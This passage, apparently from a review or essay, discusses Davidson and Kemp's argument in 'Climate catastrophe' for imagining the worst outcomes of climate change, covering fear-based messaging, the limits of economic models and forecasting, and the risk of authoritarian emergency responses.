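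### Imagining the worst of climate change

Davidson and Luke Kemp, who has criticised existential risk research as too narrow, argue in *Climate catastrophe* that researchers, activists and novelists should explore the worst that climate change could do, including the collapse of societies and human extinction. They answer critics who say that such visions misrepresent science, distract from practical solutions or make people give up.

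Davidson and Kemp's answer depends largely on separating doomists, who think catastrophe is close and unavoidable, from risk realists, who think it is one possible future that people can still prevent. A message that nothing can be done may well lead to despair, but a warning need not if it also gives people something to do. Davidson and Kemp cite a 2015 meta-analysis which found that frightening messages usually changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and which found no circumstances in which they backfired. This is decent evidence that fear does not always paralyse people, but it does not show that frightened people end up with accurate beliefs, and earlier results on climate messages were mixed.

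Davidson and Kemp argue most convincingly for imagination when they examine the alternatives. The most widely used economic model of climate damage cannot produce a permanent economic collapse, because it assumes that workers keep getting more productive and that everyone always has a job. In Betz's terms, running such a model does not show that collapse is impossible, since its designers excluded collapse beforehand. They also criticise the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill for replacing a hard question with an easier one. Ord asked whether warming would make every part of the Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill asked whether it would make farming impossible. A society might collapse long before either happened, for instance if failed harvests led to mass migration and then to war.

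A scenario can alert an analyst to such a chain of events, but Davidson and Kemp do not trust forecasters to estimate its probability. They think that even very good forecasters become less accurate when predicting more than a year ahead, and that nobody knows whether these forecasters can tell a 0.1 per cent risk from a 0.0001 per cent one.

Climate change also meets Nordmann's standard better than most imagined dangers, because the warming is already under way and scientists understand its main cause. How societies would respond to extreme warming is uncertain, but researchers who imagine those responses are extending a known process. Someone who imagines immortality has to assume the process too.

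Davidson and Kemp warn that frightened governments may answer talk of emergency with authoritarian measures, a tendency they call the "stomp reflex". A government that expected a famine might seize farms, ban protests and postpone elections, and then keep its new powers after the harvest recovered. Legislators who had imagined the famine in advance could limit those powers while people were still calm, for example by writing an expiry date into the law.
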